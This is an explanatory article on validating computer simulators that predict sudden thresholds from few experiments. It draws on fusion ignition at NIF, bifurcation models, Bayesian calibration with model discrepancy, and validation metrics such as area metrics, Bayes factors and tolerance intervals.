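# Validating simulators that predict sudden thresholds from few experiments

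## What is a threshold, and what does it mean to validate a model of one?

In February 2021, physicists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, fired 1.93 megajoules of light at a target that held a capsule of hydrogen fuel and got back 0.17 megajoules of fusion energy. That August, they fired 1.92 megajoules at an improved target and got back 1.37 megajoules. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) describes the August shot as the first controlled fusion experiment to ignite.

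Many systems have a threshold, a value of some condition beyond which the outcome changes abruptly, either in a true jump or in a very steep rise. A loaded metal plate holds and then tears, and an ocean current might weaken for decades and then collapse. The margin is the distance between the system's state and the threshold. Scientists and engineers try to predict such changes with simulators, which are computational models that take an experiment's conditions and return a predicted outcome. Usually only a handful of experiments exist to check a simulator against, and sometimes none of them crosses the threshold, so it is hard to judge how much to trust the simulator.

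*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) uses a petrol engine to explain how American laboratories judge nuclear weapons that they may no longer test. The input x is the energy of the spark, and the output R is the energy released by the fuel in a cylinder. Around a certain spark energy, R rises so steeply that the paper calls the region a cliff. Well past the cliff, R hardly depends on the spark, because the fuel burns the same way however it was lit. The paper sets the threshold at the x where R reaches a minimum acceptable value, and acknowledges that the choice of minimum is "somewhat arbitrary". This choice matters little if R rises steeply, because any sensible minimum gives nearly the same x, but if R rises gradually, the choice largely determines the threshold.

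### Where the abruptness comes from

Fusion fuel ignites through runaway feedback. Each reaction throws off a helium nucleus, the surrounding fuel stops most of these nuclei and grows hotter, and hotter fuel reacts faster. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues write the balance for each unit of fuel mass as

$$c\,\frac{dT}{dt} = f_\alpha Q_\alpha - f_B Q_B - Q_e - \frac{1}{m}\,p\,\frac{dV}{dt}$$

where T is the temperature, c the heat capacity, and Q_α the heating by helium nuclei, of which the fuel stops a fraction f_α. Heat leaves as radiation (Q_B, with a correction f_B for what the fuel reabsorbs) and by conduction (Q_e). The last term is the work that pressure p does as the volume V changes for a fuel mass m: it heats the fuel while the capsule implodes and cools it once the capsule flies apart.

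In the approximation that the same physicists use near ignition, heating rises as about the 3.6th power of temperature and radiation only as the square root, so fuel that is 10% hotter heats itself about 41% faster but radiates only about 5% more. If heating exceeds the losses for long enough, the temperature runs away within tens of picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the process continues until the fuel explodes. Heating equals radiation at roughly 50 million degrees, but the other losses raise the temperature required. Capsule material that mixes into the fuel also raises the threshold by radiating energy away. The threshold therefore depends on many other conditions, some of them hard to measure.

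A system can also jump because the state in which it was resting ceases to exist. Mathematicians call the simplest case a fold bifurcation, and *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) gives its standard equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu + x^2$$

Here x is the state and μ is a slowly changing condition. When μ is −1, the system rests at x = −1 and returns there after any push that leaves x below +1. The point x = +1 is an unstable balance point, and beyond it x grows without limit. When μ rises to −0.25, the two points move closer together, to −0.5 and +0.5. They merge at μ = 0, and above zero there is no balance point, so x grows without limit from any starting value. The resting state drifts smoothly until μ reaches zero, but it drifts faster and faster along the way. A small change in μ moves it ten times as far at μ = −0.01 as at μ = −1.

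The jump can come before or after the fold. If x is a ball in a valley, the valley grows shallower as μ rises, and *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (2024) points out that small random disturbances can then tip the system early. In the equation above, the hill that the ball must climb to escape shrinks eightfold as μ goes from −1 to −0.25. When μ rises at a finite rate in this equation, x lags behind, which delays the visible jump until after μ has passed zero. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) uses a simple model of the Earth's energy balance to show that a fast enough change can tip a system without a fold or noise. A simulator can therefore be right about where a threshold lies but wrong about when the system will jump, or the reverse.

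Other thresholds exist because people drew a line on a smooth scale. Fusion researchers call it "scientific breakeven" when a shot releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target, a gain above 1. The shot of August 2021 met nine formulations of the ignition criterion but fell short of breakeven, with a gain of 0.72. Breakeven came in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of light produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy (Abu-Shawareb, 2024). That line matters to anyone who wants a power plant, but no physical process switches on at a gain of 1. People can also disagree about where to draw the line. In Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore's latest attempts at ignition fall short*, the plasma physicist Bedros Afeyan notes that the record 2021 shot burned only 1.6% of its fuel, calls that "fizzling", and says he would count burning half the fuel as a success. Emergence, the abrupt appearance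 of an ability as an AI model grows or trains, is ambiguous in the same way, because a pass mark can make steady improvement look like a leap.

Which of these is at work matters a good deal for testing. If the threshold is a line on a smooth scale, experiments below it sample the same curve that continues above it. With runaway feedback, the term that will soon dominate is still small before the threshold, so a simulator can have it wrong and still agree with every measurement so far. At a fold, all the measurements may come from a resting state that is about to disappear, so they contain little direct evidence about where the system goes next.

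### Checking a simulator

The first step is verification, which means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. This is a mathematical exercise, so a simulator can pass it even if its equations are wrong.

Parameter fitting is the adjustment of a simulator's unknown inputs to match data. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives a simple example in which experimenters drop balls from a tower. The simulator's two unknown inputs are the strength of gravity, which could initially be anywhere from 8 to 12 metres per second squared, and a coefficient of air friction, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0. Timing twelve drops of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball, from heights of at most 60 metres, narrows both ranges.

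The engineering literature calls this step "calibration", but forecasters use the word for something else. Probability forecasts are well calibrated if events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. For example, it should rain on about 70 of 100 days with a 70% forecast of rain. A simulator with carefully fitted inputs can still produce badly calibrated forecasts. From here on, "calibration" has only the forecasters' meaning, and "parameter fitting" means adjusting the inputs.

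Validation compares a simulator's predictions with measurements to judge whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. The ball-drop simulator predicts how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. If the only question is whether the fall will last more than 10 seconds, the National Research Council suggests that the simulator might be accurate enough even before any fitting. Without air, the fall would take about 4.5 seconds, well under 10. The simulator might not be accurate enough if the time had to be correct to within tenths of a second. Not all specialists include the intended use in the definition. William Oberkampf, an engineering consultant interviewed in NAFEMS's *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), holds that validation only measures a model's accuracy, without judging whether the model is good, bad or adequate. Roy (2013), in *Fundamental concepts and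 terminology*, finds that definitions still differ significantly between communities. The disagreement is partly about wording, since somebody eventually has to decide whether the model is adequate. But it causes harm when a reader takes "we validated the model" to mean "the model is good enough" and the engineer meant only that the model had been compared with measurements.

The validation domain is the range of conditions in which anyone has compared predictions with measurements. The softball falls outside it because of the height. It is less clear whether the ball itself also puts it outside. Its size and density lie between those of the tested balls, but its surface is different, and the National Research Council calls the right correction for such differences an open question. Being inside the domain doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Oberkampf warns against assuming that accuracy is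 constant there, because every model rests on approximations that hold better under some conditions than others. This is the central worry for a threshold, because good agreement at ten points below it, where the response barely changes, only shows that the model is accurate where prediction is easy.

The value of a comparison between a model and an experiment also depends on when the prediction was made. A frozen forecast is a prediction recorded before the outcome exists. A hindcast is a model's account of an outcome that its users already knew when they fitted or ran it. The August 2021 shot yielded more than twice the energy that its designers expected. Later simulations, which used the laser power and asymmetry that the shot had actually delivered, matched many of the measurements reasonably well. This suggests that part of the earlier error came from the inputs rather than the physics.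 These hindcasts are legitimate, but they used inputs that nobody could have had before the shot.

### Scatter and ignorance

Repeats of an experiment would disagree even if the simulator were perfect. After the record shot of August 2021, the NIF team fired four more under conditions as close to it as they could manage. Divol's *Dynamics and variability in near unity gain inertial confinement fusion implosions* gives their yields as 250 to 700 kilojoules, at best about half the original. (*Three papers highlight results of record 1.3 megajoule yield experiment* (2022), a news report, puts the lowest at 430.) All four passed the simplest static threshold for ignition, so it would be too strong to say they failed to ignite. Still, the spread is wide for shots meant to be the same. Divol traces it to lopsided implosions, caused mostly by uneven laser power and capsules that were not quite round,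 and to capsule material that mixed into the fuel.

Statisticians call this kind of variation aleatoric, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Error in a friction coefficient is epistemic, so ten more drops will shrink it. More shots don't reduce shot-to-shot scatter, but they do measure its size, and *Understanding Performance Variability in Mega-Joule Class Inertial Confinement Fusion Implosions* describes repeat shots fired at NIF partly for that purpose. Some scatter that looks random is really epistemic. Divol reports that simulations reproduce the differences between the shots well once they include the imperfections measured on each one, so some of the apparent chance was ignorance about a particular capsule. Eardley and colleagues likewise count manufacturing variation as something that tighter tolerances can reduce, and treat only physical processes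 that are themselves non-deterministic as irreducible.

One kind of ignorance is model discrepancy, the systematic gap between reality and a simulator with its best parameters. It shifts every prediction made under the same conditions in the same direction, so averaging over repeats does not cancel it. The National Research Council notes that it is hard to estimate where no relevant measurements exist.

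Measurements are scarce for several reasons. Each fusion shot destroys a precisely made target. Other tests are too dangerous or politically impossible. The laboratories that Eardley and colleagues reviewed had to vouch for weapons under a test moratorium, and nobody would stop an ocean current to check a climate model. Even when an experiment can be repeated, the conditions are never identical. NIF's 192 beams behave slightly differently each time, and the layer of frozen fuel grows with a different roughness in each capsule. A successful shot can also destroy data. In August 2021, the burst of neutrons damaged electronics, and some recordings were lost.

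Weather forecasts are easy to assess because they can be compared with actual temperatures every day, while most threshold problems offer far fewer comparisons. The National Research Council compares forecast and actual temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, and finds that 90% of daily highs are within 6 degrees Fahrenheit of the official forecast. When the forecast is simply that tomorrow will be like today, the same share falls within 14 degrees.

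### The margin formula

Let m be the margin by which a simulator predicts that a system will clear its threshold, and suppose that repeats scatter around the prediction in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Both must be on the scale of the condition (spark energy, say), because the output near a cliff stretches small differences into large ones. The system crosses unless scatter carries it down by more than m, so

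$$P(\text{crossing}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable comes out below a given value. A margin of 0.5σ gives Φ(0.5), or 69%.

If the simulator overestimates the margin by an undetected amount b, the true margin is m − b and the true chance of success is Φ((m − b)/σ). When b equals one σ, the true chance is Φ(−0.5), or 31%, instead of 69%. An error no larger than the ordinary difference between two repeats is therefore enough to turn a probable success into a probable failure.

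| Predicted margin | Chance of crossing if the simulator is right | Chance if it is too optimistic by 1σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 69% | 31% |
| 1σ | 84% | 50% |
| 2σ | 98% | 84% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 98% |
| 5σ | 99.99997% | 99.997% |

Every row has the same error, a bias of one σ. At a margin of 5σ, no feasible number of experiments would reveal it, and for most purposes it wouldn't matter. At 0.5σ, it changes the predicted probability by 38 percentage points, the most that a bias of this size can at any margin. Good predictions far from a threshold are therefore weak evidence that the next prediction, close to it, will be right. The simulator may have had the same bias in the earlier cases, where it was too small to change the outcome.

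Ordinary error analysis multiplies the error in an input by the local slope of the output, which works where the slope is steady. Eardley and colleagues point out that the method breaks down at a cliff, where the slope measured on the flat ground gives no information about the drop. If a designer overestimates the energy of an engine's spark by 5%, an engine whose spark has twice the energy it needs will run just as well, but one designed with only 3% to spare will fail to light its fuel.

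The formula also assumes that the scatter follows a bell curve. Eardley and colleagues subtract an allowance for uncertainty when they define their margin, so their example of a margin twice the uncertainty corresponds to 3σ here. They give the same assurance of better than 99.8%, but add that it holds only for well-behaved scatter. A Lorentzian distribution has a similar hump but much fatter tails, which represent the chance that something is simply broken. For a Lorentzian, a margin of three times the half-width gives about 90%. Telling the two distributions apart requires observing rare large deviations, which a handful of shots will probably not contain.

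## How is a simulator fitted to a handful of experiments?

The bias b in the margin formula often comes from the way people set a simulator's unknown inputs. Traditionally, they choose the values that best fit the data and predict with those. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), proposed carrying the remaining uncertainty about the inputs into the predictions and trying to correct for the error that persists even at the best-fitting values. Much of the later statistical literature builds on their method, which they demonstrated on data from a radiation release at Tomsk, in Russia.

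### The Kennedy and O'Hagan scheme

The scheme treats each measurement z as a sum:

$$z = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here η is the simulator, x stands for the conditions that the experimenters control, and θ stands for the unknown inputs, which should have the same values in every experiment. In the ball-drop example, x is the height and θ is the strength of gravity. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, and ε is measurement noise. (Kennedy and O'Hagan also multiply η by an unknown constant, which many later accounts drop.)

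The method is Bayesian, so every unknown needs a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about it before seeing the data. For θ, this might be a range taken from theory or earlier tests, like the initial range for gravity in the ball-drop example. For ε, it is usually a bell curve around zero, whose width comes from the instrument's specification or repeated measurements.

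The discrepancy is harder because it is a whole unknown function. Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over functions. In its simplest form it has two settings: the typical size s of the discrepancy, and a distance ℓ over which discrepancies at neighbouring conditions resemble each other. Suppose the analyst knows only that the discrepancy at x₁ is δ₁. At another point x, the process then predicts

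$$\delta(x) \approx \rho\,\delta_1 \pm s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = e^{-(x-x_1)^2/2\ell^2}$$

Close to x₁, ρ is nearly 1 and the prediction is almost certain. At a distance of 3ℓ, ρ is about 0.01, so the predicted discrepancy is almost the same as the prior, with a mean of zero and the full original spread.

An analyst can build knowledge of the simulator's weaknesses into this prior. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a set of course notes for nuclear physicists, uses a version in which the typical discrepancy grows as a power of x, because its authors trust their model more at small x. This kind of prior seems sensible for a threshold approached from below, but measurements at small x contain little information about how fast the error grows at larger x.

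Bayes' theorem then combines the priors with the data:

$$p(\theta,\delta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta,\delta)\; p(\theta)\; p(\delta)$$

In practice, a computer tries thousands of values of θ. For each one, it compares the simulator's output with the measurements and calculates how probable the differences would be under the assumed discrepancy and noise. It then multiplies this probability by the prior for that θ to get its weight. The weighted values form the posterior distribution, in which values that fit badly have almost no weight.

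To predict a new experiment, the computer draws a θ from the posterior, runs the simulator at the new x, and adds a random draw of the discrepancy and the noise. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes, and the fraction that cross the threshold is the predicted probability of crossing. Near a threshold, this probability can differ a lot from the result of one run at the best-fitting θ, which gives a single outcome even when many plausible values of θ give the opposite one.

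Under this scheme, θ has one true value, which is doubtful for manufactured parts. Romero (2018), in *Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation*, uses a demonstration problem from Sandia National Laboratories in which four test beams actually differ in stiffness. He fits each beam separately, and the average estimates range from about 1.92 to 2.15 in the problem's units, a spread of about 12%. He then uses the separate values to estimate how much the whole population of beams varies. He argues that this suits sparse data better than Bayesian fitting, because anyone can trace a prediction back to the experiment behind it. However, four beams provide little information about the weakest one in a thousand.

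### Surrogates

If one run of a simulator takes an hour, 10,000 runs in sequence take more than a year, and some physics codes take days per run. Analysts therefore replace the simulator with a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of it. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The analyst runs the simulator at a set of well-spread inputs, fits the surrogate to the results, and checks how well it predicts runs left out of the fit. If it predicts them poorly, the analyst adds runs or changes the surrogate.

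The National Research Council illustrates this with its bowling-ball example. It trains a Gaussian process on twenty simulator runs at different combinations of height and gravity, this time to imitate the simulator. It then uses measured drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres to narrow the distribution of gravity, and uses the Gaussian process to turn that distribution into a range of drop times.

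A Gaussian process also estimates its own error, and the estimate grows with distance from the nearest training runs. Its computing time rises as the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes it take eight times as long. Collins and colleagues leave neural networks out of their comparison because the networks' uncertainty estimates are not yet as reliable in many practical settings.

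A simulator is harder to fit when it has many uncertain inputs. Gaffney, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Bayesian method for the analysis of inertial confinement fusion experiments*, analysed a single shot at NIF with 29 uncertain capsule properties, such as dimensions and composition. They judged that a surrogate with so many inputs would be very difficult to build, and too slow anyway for the averaging they needed. Instead, they assumed that the output changes linearly with each small change in the capsule. That assumption is reasonable for a shot far from ignition, but it would fail near a sudden threshold.

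A surrogate's stated error can be too small near a threshold, where the simulator's output turns sharply upward. The most common Gaussian processes assume that the output varies about as smoothly in one region as in another, so training runs from regions where the output is flat lead to predictions that it stays flat elsewhere. More runs near the threshold help if the analyst knows where to put them.

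### A wrong parameter or a wrong model?

When a simulator misses the data, the value of θ or the simulator's equations could be wrong. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this problem with a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator predicts that work rises in a straight line, θx. In the real machine, friction wastes a larger share of the effort as x grows, so the work is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The true θ is 0.65, the machine's efficiency at very low effort.

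O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives the estimates that result when the analyst ignores the discrepancy. With 11 measurements between x = 0.1 and x = 4, the estimate is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which is about three standard deviations too low. With 91 measurements, the analyst is more confident but still wrong, because the standard deviation falls to 0.012 while the estimate rises only to 0.571, more than six standard deviations too low.

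His second example is closer to the problem of thresholds. An object in a hot medium warms up, peaks, and cools as the medium cools. The simulator produces a curve of roughly the right shape but uses the wrong formula. When it is fitted to 91 observations from early in the warming, again without a discrepancy term, it predicts a peak of 19.4, give or take 1.55, at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.24. The early data fixed the initial slope fairly well but contained little information about the peak. When the observations extend past the peak, the fitted value is 11.85, which is much closer, but the stated error of 0.08 is still too small.

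Adding the discrepancy term to the simple machine corrects the predictions at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, and they improve as data accumulate. But the estimate of θ becomes much more uncertain and still misses 0.65. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, also find that the scheme is more robust for predicting the physical response than for estimating parameters. At x = 6, beyond the data, however, more measurements don't improve the predictions.

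The reason is simple algebra. For any θ at all, the discrepancy

$$\delta(x) = \text{reality}(x) - \eta(x,\theta)$$

makes the sum match reality perfectly. Unlimited measurements would therefore reveal how reality behaves within their range, and still not reveal θ. Statisticians say that the parameter and the discrepancy are confounded. Critics raised the problem in the published discussion of the original paper, as *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) recounts.

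Only better prior information breaks the tie. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value once they specified in the prior that the discrepancy is zero at x = 0, starts out flat, and then becomes increasingly negative, which describes friction fairly well. An analyst therefore has to know how the simulator is wrong before the data can show what θ is, and to predict beyond the data, the analyst needs the same kind of knowledge about that region too.

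Several statisticians have proposed methods that require less information. One proposal defines the "true" θ as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality on average over the tested range. This gives a unique value, 0.565 for the simple machine between 0.1 and 4, but it changes what θ means. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, instead assume that, at the true θ, the discrepancy averages to a known value, zero by default, over chosen regions. They report accurate predictions for the mirrors of chip-making machines at temperatures far above those used in the fit. The result is encouraging, but the method depends on choosing the regions well. For the simple machine, an average of zero is nearly right at very low effort and badly wrong at high effort.

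### Two fits with different thresholds

Suppose the output of some system is

$$y = \frac{a\,x}{1 - g\,x}$$

This follows from y = ax + gxy, where ax is the direct response to the condition x, and gxy is feedback that grows with the output y. The output grows without bound as x approaches the threshold, 1/g. With a = 1 and g = 0.8 the threshold is 1.25, and with a = 0.92 and g = 1.2 it is 0.83.

| x | Output if a = 1, g = 0.8 | Output if a = 0.92, g = 1.2 | Second relative to first |
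|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.105 | −4% |
| 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.242 | +2% |
| 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.431 | +9% |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 1.150 | +38% |
| 0.8 | 2.22 | 18.4 | +728% |

Three measurements of the output, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with a 10% error each, barely distinguish the two fits. If the fits start at even odds, these measurements will typically move the odds to only about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the right one. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about six such sets, or 18 experiments.

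The hydrologist Keith Beven popularized the term equifinality for this situation, in which many parameter sets fit the available data about equally well. It can arise even when the equations are exactly right, as they are here. If the analyst also allows for a discrepancy, they cannot tell the two fits apart at these points, because a discrepancy no larger than 0.04 makes the second match the first exactly.

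Suppose the first fit is the truth and the three measurements fall exactly on its curve, so the data are as favorable as possible. With equations known to be right, no discrepancy term, and flat priors on g (from zero upward) and on the logarithm of a, the 90% range for the threshold still runs from 0.71 to about 8. At x = 1 the best fit predicts an output of 5, but in 29% of posterior draws the system has already passed its threshold.

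The same formula shows how a surrogate can miss a sudden threshold. A quadratic curve through the second simulator's outputs at x = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 gives 4.0 at x = 0.8, where the simulator gives 18.4. An analyst who knew the form of the feedback could fit the surrogate to x/y instead. That quantity falls linearly to zero at the threshold, so two runs would be enough to locate it. Analysts have no such convenient formula for a real simulator.

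### What narrows the range

The next table adds one piece of evidence at a time to the three original measurements, under the same assumptions. Each new measurement also has a 10% error and happens to fall exactly on the first curve.

| Added evidence | 90% range for the threshold | Chance that the threshold lies below x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 to about 8 | 29% |
| A repeat at x = 0.3 | 0.75 to about 7 | 26% |
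| A separate test showing that a is exactly 1 | 0.90 to 2.4 | 15% |
| A new experiment at x = 0.5 | 0.96 to 2.5 | 8% |
| The feedback part of the output, measured at x = 0.3 | 1.05 to 1.5 | 1% |

Measuring an intermediate quantity is the best way to tell the two fits apart here, and it doesn't require experiments any closer to the threshold. At x = 0.3 the total outputs of the two fits differ by only 9%, but the feedback part differs by 64% (0.095 in one and 0.155 in the other). The totals are close only because the fit with stronger feedback has a weaker direct response.

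Measuring the feedback separately requires a more precise instrument, because a 10% error in the feedback is only about 2% of the total output. Extra measurements can also show that no value of θ is right. Gaffney, Clark and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Analysis of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments at the National Ignition Facility*, compared 1,024 simulations with three measurements of the same NIF shot: the speed of the implosion, its timing, and how much of the capsule wall remained. None of the simulations matched all three, and a broad range of inputs came about equally close.

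A variant that needs no new experiments uses intermediate quantities that the simulator already calculates. In *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026) predict the binding energies of atomic nuclei, and let the discrepancy depend on a few such quantities instead of on the simulator's basic inputs. They limit the size of the discrepancy so that it doesn't absorb what the parameters should explain, and they report better predictions than with their baseline methods. However, somebody has to choose among many candidate quantities, and a new case's intermediate quantities can lie outside the range covered by the existing data even when its basic inputs look ordinary.

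Separate component tests supply a prior for θ. In the NIF analysis, one unknown was how strongly carbon in the capsule wall absorbs X-rays, and a plain fit to the shot multiplied the standard value by 1.79. When Gaffney and colleagues added a prior based on existing knowledge of the physics, the multiplier fell to 1.23. When they also allowed for variation between capsules, it fell to 1.13, with an error of about 0.25, so it was consistent with the standard value. Most of the reduction came from the prior, so the result is only as reliable as the earlier opacity research. The plain fit still seems more dangerous, because Gaffney and colleagues warn that tuning a code to match one set of data can destroy its predictive power far from those data.

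Component tests take time and sometimes a separate facility, and the conditions in them may not match those in the full system. An error in a component test is also easy to miss. Suppose a component test in the feedback example leads us to fix a at 0.92 when its true value is 1. The best-fitting g then rises to about 1.06, and the predicted threshold drops from 1.25 to 0.94. The fit is still within 6% of all three measurements.

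The remaining option is to choose the next experiment well. The formal method is to calculate how much each candidate experiment is expected to change the posterior, then run the one with the largest expected change. A less formal method is to measure where rival fits disagree most. A fourth measurement at x = 0.5 narrows the range far more than a repeat at 0.3, although both are single experiments with the same error.

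In this example the disagreement keeps growing up to x = 0.83, so the most informative experiment is also the one closest to a possible runaway. If the second fit is correct, a test at x = 0.8 would produce more than forty times the output of a test at 0.3, which might destroy the apparatus. Small errors in setting x also matter more there. Under the second fit, setting x 1% too high at 0.8 raises the output by about a third. In some systems, such as ocean currents, experimenters can't set x at all.

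An experiment chosen this way can only distinguish between models that someone has thought of. If the real feedback weakens at high output, both fits are wrong and there may be no threshold. Even then, a measurement at x = 0.5 could match one of the two curves.

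## How many experiments does it take to test a threshold forecast?

Whether a measurement matches a predicted curve depends on how the analyst measures agreement. *Thermal challenge problem*, by Hills, Dowding and Swiler, summarizes several approaches to the same validation exercise. All of them led to the conclusion that the design would fail a regulatory requirement, but their estimated probabilities differed by about a factor of ten. The approaches also used the data differently, so the measure of agreement explains only part of that difference.

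### Comparing measured outcomes

Suppose that an experiment yields a number and the simulator predicts a distribution. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, express the mismatch as an area:

$$d = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(x) - S_n(x)|\,dx$$

Here F(x) is the predicted probability of an outcome of at most x, and S_n(x) is the fraction of the n measurements that are at most x. On a graph, F is usually a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1, and S_n is a staircase that rises at each measurement. The area between the two has the same units as the outcome. It is small only if the measurements match both the predicted average and the predicted scatter.

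An analyst can compute the area from a single measurement, but *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering* (Oberkampf, 2007) points out that the area can't then be zero, because a single step can't match a whole curve. If the prediction is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the smallest possible area from one measurement is 0.80σ, which occurs when the measurement equals the predicted median. A perfect prediction gives an average area of 1.13σ with one measurement, 0.69σ with three and 0.39σ with ten, so an area of 0.7σ after three measurements is no sign of a faulty simulator.

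Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, respond to small samples with extra caution. They widen the simulator's prediction by the area multiplied by a safety factor, which for k measurements is

$$F_s = 1.25 + \frac{3.3}{k^{1/3}}$$

This gives about 3.5 for three measurements and 2.8 for ten. Choudhary and colleagues worked on a problem about a fictional company that had 450 storage tanks, with data from only six of them, and required a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. After adding all the uncertainties, they could only place the probability between 0 and 3.4 in 1,000, so they judged the tanks unsafe.

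Experiments on a threshold rarely repeat the same conditions, so each measurement may have its own predicted distribution F_i. Ferson and colleagues convert each measurement x_i into u_i = F_i(x_i), the predicted probability of an outcome no greater than x_i. If the predictions are right, the u values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the conditions were. Ten shots of ten different designs can then serve as one test with ten data points, although the result is no longer in physical units.

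The area has some awkward properties. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023) repeats a criticism that noisier measurements can bring the observed distribution closer to a broad prediction, so a worse experiment can make the model look better. It uses a reliability metric instead, the probability that prediction and measurement differ by less than a tolerance ε:

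$$r = P(-\varepsilon < y_{\text{measured}} - y_{\text{predicted}} < \varepsilon)$$

More noise lowers r as long as the average error is within the tolerance. With few data, though, the analyst has to assume a value for the experimental scatter. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, object that the area metric often reduces to a difference between two averages. In an engineering standard's example with ten beams, an 8.4% difference between the averages was enough that the shapes of the distributions did not affect the result.

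An older approach is the t-test, which rejects the model if the average measurement is too far from the prediction. The allowed difference depends on the number of measurements and their standard deviation, s. At the usual 5% significance level, the average of three measurements must differ from the prediction by 2.5s before the test rejects the model, but with ten measurements 0.72s is enough. A laboratory that does fewer experiments therefore makes it easier for its own simulator to pass. Ling and Mahadevan (2012), in *Quantitative model validation techniques*, stress that passing doesn't prove the model true. They also note that with large samples the test rejects almost any model, because almost none is exactly right.

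### The Bayes factor and its alternative

The Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

$$B = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_0)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)}$$

The Bayes factor B is the probability of the data under H₀, the hypothesis that the simulator is right, divided by the probability of the same data under H₁, some alternative. Bayes factors from independent measurements multiply. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the probability of H₀ after seeing the data is B/(1 + B).

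It is often unclear what H₁ should be. If nobody has a rival model, Ling and Mahadevan suggest a uniform distribution over some range of outcomes, and warn that the limits of the range affect the result. With a bell-curve prediction and negligible measurement noise, a measurement z standard deviations from the predicted mean gives

$$B = \frac{W}{\sigma}\,\phi(z)$$

where W is the width of the range and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose that three independent measurements each miss by 2σ. If the range is 10σ wide, each gives a factor of 0.54 and the three together give 0.16, so the simulator's probability falls from 50% to 14%. If the range is 100σ wide, the combined factor is 157 and the probability rises to 99.4%.

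Dvurecenska, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic metric for the validation of computational models*, reject the Bayes factor as a validation metric because the choice of prior is subjective. Their own metric needs at least five or six data points, and their objection is much weaker when there is a specific rival model, the case statisticians originally designed the Bayes factor for. For example, the two fits with thresholds at 1.25 and 0.83 both make definite predictions at x = 0.5, so nobody has to invent a prior range.

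### Tolerance intervals and safety limits

A tolerance interval is a range that contains a stated share of all future outcomes with a stated confidence. Its usual form is

$$\bar{x} \pm k\,s$$

where x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the measurements. With unlimited data from a bell curve, k = 1.96 covers 95% of outcomes. To have 90% confidence of covering that share, an analyst needs k = 6.9 with three measurements, 4.9 with four, and 3.0 with ten. The extra width covers the chance that a few measurements happened to fall close together.

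Romero (2014), in *Perspectives from Applied Model Verification and Validation*, recommends intervals of this kind for sparse data and applies them to steel pipes that Sandia heated and pressurized until they failed. The four tests had slightly different conditions, so he first adjusted the results to common conditions. He then compared high and low percentiles of the failure pressure instead of whole distributions. The simulator's low percentile erred on the unsafe side for its intended use, an error that comparing averages can hide. Romero also warns that a model can match the average and still understate the scatter. In the margin formula, understating the scatter matters as much as overstating the margin.

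The tolerance interval assumes a normal distribution. Conformal intervals, which AI researchers have applied to training runs, do not require that assumption but need at least 19 earlier cases for 95% coverage.

None of these measures takes account of the distance to the threshold. Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues (2017), in *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, describe a criterion from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that does. Let S be the simulated value, D the measured value and T the safety limit. The criterion uses two distances:

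$$E = |S - D|, \qquad \Omega = |T - S|$$

E is the simulator's error, and Ω is the simulated distance to the limit. If E is less than Ω, the measured value must be on the same side of the limit as the simulated one. The analyst puts a 95% confidence interval around both E and Ω, and the model passes only if the interval for E lies entirely below the interval for Ω.

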